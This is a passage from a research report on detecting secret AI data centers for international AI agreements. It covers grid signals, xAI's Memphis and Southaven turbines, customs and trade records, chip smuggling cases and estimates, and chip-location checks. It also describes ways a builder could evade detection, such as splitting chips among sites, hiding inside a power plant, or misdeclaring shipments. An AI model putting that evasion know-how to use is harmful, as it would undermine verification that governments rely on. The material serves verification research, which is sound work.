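| New transmission line | Yes, as a cleared strip and towers | Planning and land offices |
| Substation and transformers | Yes, unless they are indoors | The utility |
| The site's own demand | No | The utility and the customer |
| Regional or national demand | No | Grid operators, hourly in the United States and much of Europe, less often elsewhere |

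In the United States, connection requests can become public early. Epoch AI uses announcements of new loads from MISO, a grid operator in the middle of the country, and many of those loads are large data centers. Similarly, a Kentucky cooperative's records mentioned a 2.2 GW data center months before anyone named the company behind it. In many other countries, utilities keep such requests private.

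A searcher can follow a new transmission line to the site it supplies, though that site could be a mine, a smelter or a new town rather than a data center. In a forest, a cleared strip 40 m wide is four Sentinel-2 pixels across and runs for kilometres, so it may be easier to notice than a roof. In a desert there is no cleared strip to see, so the observer needs a high-resolution image to find the towers or their shadows.

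A site's own electricity demand would be the best evidence, but outsiders seldom have that data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that a foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid, though coarse measurements would probably catch only large violations. Everyone else must rely on published totals, which cover a whole region or country.

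### How 130 MW compares with a national grid

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers for 100,000 chips need about 130 MW. Other IT equipment and cooling raise the site's maximum to roughly 175 to 205 MW. At typical loads the site would average 105 to 160 MW, so 130 MW is also a reasonable estimate of its draw from the grid on an ordinary day. Colossus has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, or 150 MW per 100,000 chips.

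The table compares 130 MW with the approximate peak demand of four power systems.

| Power system | Peak demand | 130 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.65 GW | 20% |
| Kazakhstan | 16 GW | 0.8% |
| Great Britain | 45 GW | 0.3% |
| India | 250 GW | 0.05% |

Malta could not hide such a load in its statistics. Demand there peaks on hot summer days, when people run their air conditioners, so the load's share of demand would be even larger on a mild night. Night-time demand is the best place to look on any small grid, because a data center raises it as much as it raises the evening peak, while most other growth adds more demand at some hours than at others. Desalination plants and aluminium smelters also run around the clock, though, so the observer would know only that a large, steady customer had arrived.

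In Kazakhstan, a 130 MW load is smaller than a normal year's growth in demand, so an outsider with the annual figures would see nothing unusual. In Britain, demand can change by much more than that within a single evening. When England's 1990 World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended, so many people switched on their kettles that demand jumped by about 2,800 MW, more than 20 times as much. In India, a slightly hotter afternoon would raise demand enough to hide the load.

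*Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites, as a precedent, economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. But they were looking for an error in the size of a whole economy, and one data center is a far smaller discrepancy.

As chips become more efficient, data centers become harder to find through their power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. With Nvidia's B300, matching the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s already takes only about 81 MW of IT power. A builder can also make detection harder by dividing the chips among several sites. According to the same paper, a cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little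 to find through power use.

National demand is therefore nearly useless for finding a single site on a large grid, although the same 130 MW is very obvious to the engineers who run the local substation.

### How utilities find illegal cryptocurrency mines

Utilities already search for hidden computers, because cryptocurrency miners steal electricity. The basic method is to put a meter on the feeder, the line that supplies a neighborhood or an industrial estate, and compare it with the customers' meters:

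unexplained loss = energy sent into the feeder − energy billed − normal losses in the wires

If a miner has bypassed the meter, the loss goes up and stays up all night. Inspectors then search the buildings on that feeder.

Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national utility had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal cryptocurrency mining at 13,827 premises, or about 330,000 ringgit each. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, an average site that ran for a year would have drawn about 75 kilowatts, less than one Nvidia NVL72 rack. A site that ran for only six months would have drawn about 150 kilowatts. So a utility can find loads about a thousand times smaller than 130 MW, though the losses went on for more than five years and nobody knows how many mines the inspectors missed.

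Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency mines were closer in size to a data center. Many miners moved there after China banned the industry in mid-2021, and national electricity demand grew by about 8% that year, compared with the usual 1 to 2%. Officials estimated that unregistered miners drew up to 1,200 MW. In February 2022 the energy ministry reported disconnecting 13 illegal mines that together drew 202 MW, averaging about 16 MW each. If these mines arrived soon after China's ban, they had lasted around eight months.

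The growth in national demand showed that something was wrong only because hundreds of megawatts were added at once, and it couldn't show where the mines were. The 13 mines together amounted to a little over 1% of the country's peak demand, which is within normal growth.

Iranian President Hassan Rouhani said in 2021 that unlicensed cryptocurrency miners were using about 2,000 MW. The authorities have offered rewards to people who report mines, which suggests that electricity meters alone were not enough to find them. Years later, the authorities were still finding mining machines.

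These cases are good evidence of what a utility can detect, but much weaker evidence of what a foreign observer can detect. In each country, the searchers controlled the grid and the miners were hiding from them. A government that builds a secret data center can give it a proper meter and pay the bill. Its electricity use then causes no unexplained loss and appears only in records that outsiders can't read. The mining cases are more relevant to a company or criminal group that hides computing capacity from its own government.

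### Reading the substations at Colossus

The first Colossus site, in Memphis, shows how much an outsider can learn from substations when the utility shares information. A satellite image from October 2025 shows a third substation there, in addition to the existing 8 MW substation and the planned 150 MW one that the utility had marked in July 2024. The third is about as big as the 150 MW one, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

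The utility's statements support this. In May 2025 it said that xAI, as the owner was then called, was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, and that a new substation was being built for the purpose. Of the power xAI was already receiving, 8 MW came through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one.

The substation had a capacity of 150 MW, but the utility seems to have sent 142 MW through it because the customer's total allowance was 150 MW and the other 8 MW came from elsewhere. The Federation treats the gap as a sign that imagery gives only rough figures. That is probably too harsh on the method, since a substation's capacity doesn't have to match the power flowing through it.

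A stronger reason for caution is that the inference was not a blind test, since the utility had announced the size of the extra supply five months before the satellite took the picture. The inference also compared two substations that the same utility built for the same customer, so a yard of that size in another country may not supply 150 MW. The number and size of the transformers would be a better guide than the area of the concrete, but they give only a maximum because utilities often install a spare.

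The substations showed that the grid was supplying 150 MW in spring 2025 to a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. If the site was already running at more than half that capacity, the rest of its power had to come from another source.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

The power came from gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by a legal group that opposes the company, credits residents with noticing them first. The local chamber of commerce announced the project on June 5, 2024. By August 1, the group had heard enough about turbines to ask the county for their permits, and the county found none.

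The turbines later became the subject of a lawsuit over a second gas plant, in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The table combines that timeline with the NAACP's federal *Complaint* (2026) and later counts.

| Date | Turbines on site | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis: 16 (105 MW) | None, and no application |
| January 2025 | Memphis: no count | Application for 15 |
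| March 31, 2025 | Memphis: 35 (421 MW) | Application pending |
| July 2, 2025 | Memphis: no count | County approves 15 |
| August 1, 2025 | Southaven: 3 | None; the state had called them exempt |
| October 19, 2025 | Memphis: 12 | 15 allowed |
| October 31, 2025 | Southaven: 18 | None |
| January 3, 2026 | Southaven: at least 27 (495 MW) | None |
| March 10, 2026 | Southaven: at least 27 | State approves 41 of other models |
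| May 15, 2026 | Southaven: 57 | Dispute in court |

The Federation of American Scientists gives a different account of Memphis, writing that the company was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 in the photographs clearly violated them. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, also reported in 2025 that the site had permission for 15.

The records don't support this. The company applied for a permit for 15 turbines only in January 2025, and the county health department issued it on July 2, according to the department's account in the Tri-State Defender. The earlier dates come mostly from the company's opponents, but the county's defense is consistent with them. The county cited no earlier permit and argued that the turbines didn't need one because they counted as "nonroad engines", a category normally used for things like construction equipment, according to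 the NAACP.

An aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025, showed 35 turbines at the site, more than twice the 15 that the company had asked to run. Because 15 was a request and not a legal limit, the photograph could not show whether any of the turbines were illegal, which depended on the meaning of the Clean Air Act.

The number of turbines was also a poor guide to their power. The 16 turbines of August 2024 averaged 6.6 MW, while the 19 that followed averaged almost 17 MW. An observer who assumed that all 35 were the size of the early ones would have estimated 230 MW, a little over half their true capacity. An observer could also have overestimated the site's capacity by adding all the turbines to the 150 MW from the grid, which gives 571 MW of supply, nearly double the published figure.

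After the photographs became public, Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center had the site photographed again, this time with a thermal camera, and reported on April 24 that more than 30 were in use. Running turbines are among the easiest things to detect with a thermal camera, because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air from a chiller.

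In June 2025 the group gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP. It was still complaining about unpermitted turbines when the county issued the permit on July 2, but xAI later removed those turbines. The Federation counted 12 turbines in the October image and concluded that xAI had changed its behavior in response to complaints.

### What the Memphis count missed

That conclusion applies only within the Memphis site. In the same month, the company had 18 turbines without an air permit in Southaven, less than ten miles away. They supplied Colossus 2, about a mile from the turbines.

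Early signs of this appeared in documents. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* describes papers submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency in March 2025, in which the company considered 1.56 GW of turbines for its second site. The law center got the papers through a freedom-of-information request. In July, an affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, and the company told Mississippi's regulator about its turbines. The regulator replied that they were exempt because they were on trailers and would stay less than a year.

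The first three turbines arrived by August 1. According to the law center, the first public sign that they were operating came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise. The regulator therefore knew roughly three months before the public did, even though the site was in a suburb of a large American city and activists were already watching the company. An aircraft had photographed 18 turbines on October 31, and its thermal camera showed at least nine running.

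Satellite pictures from February 9, March 3 and April 7, 2026 each showed at least 27 turbines. The law center says that six more arrived in March, but the NAACP marked only 27 in its April 7 picture. The extra six may have stood apart from the others, or they may have arrived shortly after the picture was taken. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026) reports only that the NAACP alleged they were there by April 14.

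After that, the total rose too fast for monthly images to track. The Memphis Flyer reported, citing the regulator's emails, that it was 46 in early May and 57 by May 15. In *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*, written for the law center, Meyer (2026) reports that the total was 59 in June and that the US Justice Department did not dispute this number when it intervened on the company's side.

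Comparing the number of turbines with the permit, without checking makes and models, could also have misled an observer here. In March 2026 the state approved 41 turbines for the site. Somebody who counted 27 would have thought the plant was well within its limit. But the NAACP says the permit covers different makes and models, and none of the 27.

Recent rulings have gone against xAI. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines need permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports on thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines. Earthjustice, another group representing the NAACP, says the footage was taken nearly two weeks after the agency's ruling. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on October 30 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources"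 and let the case continue. The court has not yet decided what penalties, if any, xAI must pay.

### What on-site generation adds to the picture

A data center that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's demand figures or connection requests, but observers can look for its power plant instead. Epoch AI expects nearly all such sites to connect to the grid eventually, though a secret one might not.

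At the Southaven plant, for example, the NAACP lists concrete pads under the turbines, gas lines, electrical lines, at least ten transformers between the rows and two white buildings that probably hold switches. The shape of the exhaust stacks also helps to identify the turbine models. The smaller turbines, at 13 MW each, have round stacks, while most of the larger ones, at 22 to 25 MW, have rectangular ones. The Federation's guide lists round stacks as a feature to look for, but an analyst who looked only for those at Southaven in January 2026 could have missed 12 turbines totaling 288 MW, more than half the plant's capacity.

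The observer also has to look beyond the data center's fence. The Southaven plant is a mile from the buildings it supplies and in a different state, so a different regulator holds its records.

Exhaust is a weaker sign than the turbines themselves. The law center cites a study based on NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide in the Memphis air after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. The rise is consistent with turbine exhaust, but traffic, weather and other industry also affect the level, and a 3% rise would not have led anyone to the site. Pollution controls weaken the signal further. By the NAACP's estimate, the 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 495 MW. The permit for the planned 41 turbines allows 423 tons a year from 1,200 MW, about a tenth as much per megawatt. But the control equipment is itself large, adding a boxy duct and a stack about three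 stories high to the smaller turbines.

Fuel is harder to do without. Suppose a remote site has no gas pipeline and runs 130 MW of diesel generators at 40% efficiency. Diesel holds about 36 million joules per litre, so the site burns

130 MW ÷ 0.40 ÷ 36 MJ per litre ≈ 9 litres per second

That is 780,000 litres, or 26 tanker trucks of 30,000 litres each, every day of the year. An observer would have a good chance of seeing the trucks, the storage tanks or the road. A buried gas pipeline is harder to see once grass has grown over it, but its construction leaves a long scar.

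Some power sources need no fuel deliveries and produce no exhaust. A solar farm that averaged 130 MW would cover about ten square kilometres and be obvious in free satellite images. A hydroelectric dam or nuclear reactor would be harder to identify as a data center's power source, especially if it already existed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. The data center would need no new power line, and public grid data would show only that the plant was delivering less than before, which could equally result from a dry year or a broken turbine.

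According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and hundreds of megawatts of covert power would be difficult but feasible for a state. That seems right for the few states that already build reactors. A reactor also releases about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, so one supplying 130 MW would add about 260 MW of heat to what the chips give off.

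## Following chips and equipment through trade records

A hidden data center needs chips however it gets its power, and nearly every country imports them. An observer can therefore trace chip shipments to a country, then to a company, and possibly to an address. The trail starts with only a few manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

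### Customs codes and shipping papers

Traders declare goods to customs under a numerical code, and almost every country uses the same first six digits. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its separate accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. Code 8471.50 also covers ordinary servers. Laptops have their own six-digit code, so the site's warning that the codes can't be used alone to tell AI servers from cheap laptops applies mainly to figures that stop at four digits.

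Where customs agencies publish the weight of imports, the price per kilogram can help identify AI servers. Malaysian officials valued 30 AI servers that they seized in October 2026 at $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so if the seized servers weighed about the same, they were worth about $3,100 per kilogram. An ordinary server that weighs 25 kg and costs $10,000 is worth $400 per kilogram. If the average price of a country's server imports jumps from hundreds of dollars per kilogram to thousands, many of the newly imported servers are probably for AI.

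A bill of lading is the receipt a shipping company issues for cargo. It lists the sender, the recipient, the ports, the weight and a short description of the goods. US customs releases these details for imports that arrive by sea, and data companies resell them, along with shipment records from some other countries. A recipient's name is far more useful to an observer than a national total, because it can lead to records of a land purchase or a permit. But AI servers are valuable and fairly light, so they mostly travel by air, which the American sea records don't cover. The recipient on the form may also be a freight company or a bank, and a smuggler can lie about the contents.

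C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips, enough to fill six of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its total leaves out shipments that traders described falsely or vaguely.

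### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

A legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, once in the exporter's statistics and once in the importer's. An observer can compare the two:

gap = imports that the buyer's country records − exports that the seller's country records

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made this comparison for Epoch AI. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

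$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

At $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 105,000 chips, enough for 150 to 215 MW of IT power, depending on the model.

Smuggled chips can show up in China's statistics because selling them is not illegal there. A smuggler has a strong reason to deceive Malaysian customs but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs.

Such a gap can also have innocent explanations, but some are too small to matter here. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't, but for servers that adds a few percent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but an average month of this trade is only about $160 million.

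The country of origin is a much bigger problem. China attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while the exporting country records where it is sending them. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are accurate, but China's recorded imports from Malaysia exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China by the full price of the server. Malaysia makes servers in bulk. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's newer plant there can ship up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). An observer can test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to account for the gap.

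Differences in classification can also cause a gap. If one country files a server under 8471.50 and the other files it as computer parts under 8473.30, the server is missing from one side of the comparison. Adding the two codes together on both sides corrects for this. It doesn't correct for a server declared as an electrical component, and an analyst can't tell from the statistics whether that declaration was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to hide the shipment.

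Hong Kong complicates all of these comparisons. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) explains that UN statistics treat it as separate from mainland China, so a chip shipped between the two counts as an export and inflates the world total. Goods can also be held there. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so this stockpile was nearly as large as the best estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025.

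Chips inside other products are even harder to follow. The United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips, or 3% of world imports, but AEI calculates that its consumption implies a net share of around 15%. Most of the difference presumably enters the country inside phones, cars and servers assembled abroad.

So Juniewicz's description of the Malaysian figures as "consistent with" smuggling seems about right. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but ordinary servers shipped by an ordinary route may account for some of it. A sudden rise in trade is just as ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia accelerated after the United States restricted chip sales to China. Smuggling could explain this, but in spring 2025 other possible explanations included buyers rushing to purchase ahead of a new American rule and Malaysia's own data-center boom.

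Customs data work better for estimating where very large shares of the world's AI chips are. Epoch AI has combined them with domestic production figures to do this. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An error of a few billion dollars would hardly change those percentages, but it could account for an entire secret data center.

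### The chip ledger

Another way to look for missing chips is to subtract the AI chips with a known owner from the total that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures for roughly the end of 2025.

| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. The number of physical chips is smaller, since one Nvidia B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

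Epoch AI arrived at the 15.7 million by estimating total sales from the manufacturers' revenue and dividing them among buyers using company disclosures, spending figures, analysts' estimates and press reports, not by tracing serial numbers. The result shows who bought the chips but not where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not assign its totals to countries, and American companies often build abroad. When an AI company rents chips, the cloud company counts as the owner. "China" means companies based there, whose chips are mostly but not all inside the country. Some chips with a known owner may not be in a data center, because manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a factory that assembles servers.

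The ledger still limits how large a hidden cluster could be. If every named company's chips are where they should be, a secret site would have to get its chips from the remaining 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of those could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

This bound rules out only a secret site larger than almost any public one, because a million H100-equivalents is nearly as many as Colossus 2 has. The million is also a guess about what further tracing would find, and the ledger has contained errors of the same size. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI removed around 1 million H100-equivalents from the "other" category because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the older data, their 3.36 million should be nearer 2.4 million.

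The assumption about named companies is the more serious weakness. A government with a large domestic cloud company could fill a secret building with chips the company bought openly. The ledger would list those chips under the company's name, so the bound would not apply to them.

The totals have also grown. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, and Huawei to make 1.5 million, equal to 880,000. Adding these to the ledger gives 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, not counting new chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and at that rate the total would be 67 million. If 5% of the total is still unaccounted for, the bound on the size of a hidden cluster has risen from 1 million to between 2 and 3 million.

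### How many chips smugglers get through

Smugglers try to defeat this kind of tracing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's. Running them all would take 530 to 960 MW of IT power, depending on the chips.

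Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. One starts from the chips that indictments and journalists say went missing outside China:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The known cases add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling becomes known, and its estimate based on these cases has a median of 530,000. The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It has a median of 700,000 but is very uncertain, because the inputs for 2024 range from 38 to 150 dealers and from 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer.

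The 25% detection rate is hard to support or refute, because it comes partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10%, the first estimate would be two and a half times as high. The total for known cases is also uncertain, because 89% of it comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, that were still allegations when the report was published in April 2026.

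Other researchers have reached similar numbers, but the estimates are not independent, so their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS model of dealers. CNAS relied partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) calls that data patchy and likely unreliable.

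ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also tried to check China's total computing capacity by adding up what Chinese companies would need for their work. It arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.7 million from counting chips and cloud access. The author admits to a lot of guessing, and a colleague had published the 2.7 million figure the day before.

Shipment records seem to be a very weak way to detect smuggled chips. If Epoch AI is right that smugglers moved about 466,000 physical chips, the roughly 440 that C4ADS found by name are about one in a thousand.

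### What exposed the smugglers

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count. The servers went to a company that posed as the final customer, and brokers then moved them to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) says the group allegedly used fake equipment to fool an American inspector. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, who had allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports. *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (Slashdot, 2026) links the two cases.

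The American indictment alleges that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025, ten or eleven months before the public learned about them. Export officials knew sooner, since they had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the charges. The indictment also alleges that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was ordering. An analyst who knew about the orders could have compared them with the cooling equipment at the buyer's sites and noticed that the sites couldn't run that many servers.

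Bloomberg's reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites had found about 86,000. The other 50,000 could fill a data center with 100 MW of IT power. The discrepancy became public in late 2025, perhaps two years after the imports began. It may have an innocent explanation, such as chips in a warehouse or at an assembler, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS has since reported that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which adds to the suspicion that chips went there but doesn't show where any of them are.

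On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport and found 30 servers declared as electric components. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that in June, officers found 72 servers worth $13 million at the same airport, listed in their papers as computer components. Customs officials believe the same syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts.

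If each of the 30 servers held eight chips, the October shipment contained 240. Filling a 100 MW data center with B300s would take about 200 shipments of that size. Suppose inspectors catch only 2% of shipments, each with the same chance. The probability that all 200 get through is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

Even poor inspection makes it hard to supply a large site through many small shipments, because at least one is likely to be caught. This assumes that each shipment's chance of being caught is independent of the others, which wouldn't be true if the smuggler had bribed the right official. A builder could also place a few huge orders through a plausible buyer, as in the Super Micro case, but large orders can attract scrutiny. One Chinese broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff.

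In smaller cases, one warning sign an outsider could look for is a buyer with no obvious use for the goods. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes prosecutions in which a front company bought the chips legally in the United States, the paperwork named a customer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the chips on to China. One front company was Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, and a real-estate company would stand out in a list of AI processor buyers.

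Investigators also have evidence that no outside observer can get, such as the encrypted messages that Gerut (2026) describes in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Even with this evidence, the public cases mostly trace chips to companies and ports, and usually don't identify the building where the chips end up.

### Rules on where chips may go

As of late 2026, chip rules mostly control the movement of chips between countries. The United States has required licenses for exports of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and has since relaxed some of them. In early 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to an interview with Malaysia's trade minister reported by Fortune (2025). Malaysia now requires a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them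 through the country. The US Commerce Department has also said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licenses, except for companies based in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

A permit helps because it creates a record naming the recipient, and because officials have a reason to investigate and seize goods shipped without one. But it doesn't show where a chip is a year after delivery. A registry of chip locations would show this if its entries were accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found the idea of a registry in seven of them.

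Inspectors could check such a registry over the internet. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 km away, so it can't be in China. Timing responses this way can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but it can't show which building the chip is in. It also can't locate a chip whose owner has disconnected it, although inspectors would at least know to look for a chip that stopped responding.

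### Transformers, turbines and chillers

A data center also needs heavy equipment, which is in some ways easier to follow than chips. A large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so it travels by ship and then on a special trailer, and it is easy to recognize. Customs codes for power equipment are also more specific than those for servers, since several cover only equipment above a minimum size.

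The table shows what a site with 130 MW of facility power might import. The counts assume 50 to 80 megavolt-ampere (MVA, roughly the same as MW) transformers with one spare, 3 MW generators, 2 MW chillers, and 13 to 25 MW turbines like those at Southaven.

| Equipment | Customs code | Number | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers above 10 MVA | 8504.23 | 3 or 4 | Utilities, mines, smelters |
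| Diesel generators above 375 kVA | 8502.13 | About 45 | Hospitals, mines, factories |
| Chillers | 8418.69 | About 55 | Shopping malls, factories |
| Gas turbines above 5 MW, if there is no grid supply | 8411.82 | 6 to 10 | Power companies, oil and gas fields |

Importing transformers, generators or chillers is not suspicious in itself, since a mine might need the transformers and a shopping mall the chillers. But if one unknown company in a small country imports 45 large generators and 55 chillers in the same year, it is very likely building a data center. National totals would reveal this only in a country that rarely buys such equipment, so the observer needs shipment records that identify the companies involved.

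The equipment can also give an earlier warning than the chips, because the builder has to order it first. In 2025, buyers of large transformers often waited two years or more. However, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which dominate the market for large gas turbines, rarely list their customers when they report total orders to investors. They do tend to announce big sales. In 2025, GE Vernova and Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, publicized an order for 29 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1 GW. Such an announcement identifies the buyer and the capacity, though the buyer may spread the turbines over several sites.

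Lenders can reveal more than manufacturers because they want a legal claim on what they finance, which may be a data center or its chips. In the United States, a lender usually registers this claim in a public filing that names the borrower and describes the collateral. Outside investors may own part of a site through a company set up for that purpose, as they will at Meta's Hyperion. Bond documents and stock-exchange filings can add the location, the tenant and the expected opening date.

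A government that pays for its own data center needs no lender, so there would be no lender filings to find. China makes its own transformers, generators and chillers, and Huawei's chips can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center without crossing a border. Trade records are therefore most useful for tracking a builder that has to import everything, such as a small state or a company working outside its home country.

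## A worked case: Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia

Huawei's campus in Horinger, south of Inner Mongolia's capital, Hohhot, is a hard case because trade records and online permits contain little about it. Outsiders have to measure it from satellite images, company documents and a few local notices, as Cottier and Bye did for Epoch AI in November 2026.

### A site that was public from the start

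Work on the campus began with a groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023. Three days later, China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) gave the location, an area of 398 hectares and a planned capacity of more than a million servers. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to the day of the ceremony, probably relying on the announcement rather than images for the exact day.

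The earliest description by an outside analyst seems to be Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. It refers to September 2024 news as recent, so it probably appeared that autumn, about a year after the ceremony. It still listed Huawei's facilities as planned, perhaps because its data came from news reports and company announcements.

Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites at launch, all American, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so Epoch AI must have added Horinger later. Cottier and Bye's study came out 37 months after the groundbreaking and 17 months after the first building seems to have started running.

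Secrecy didn't cause any of this delay. A state newspaper had published the location in English within a week, and the district had been attracting data centers since China Telecom started one there in 2011. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether anyone would find a hidden site. It is a better test of how well analysts can estimate IT power, but an incomplete one, because nobody has published the campus's true figure to check the estimate against.

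The right buildings can be hard to find on a Chinese map, even with a place name. Architecture of Territory's *The Production of Cloud* (2026), an atlas from ETH Zurich, describes blurred satellite images and roads drawn straight through data centers on Google Maps. Chinese rules require public maps to use a distorted coordinate system, which can shift roads by hundreds of metres relative to a satellite image. An observer can avoid the shift by buying images directly and using the coordinates that come with them.

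### Which buildings hold AI chips

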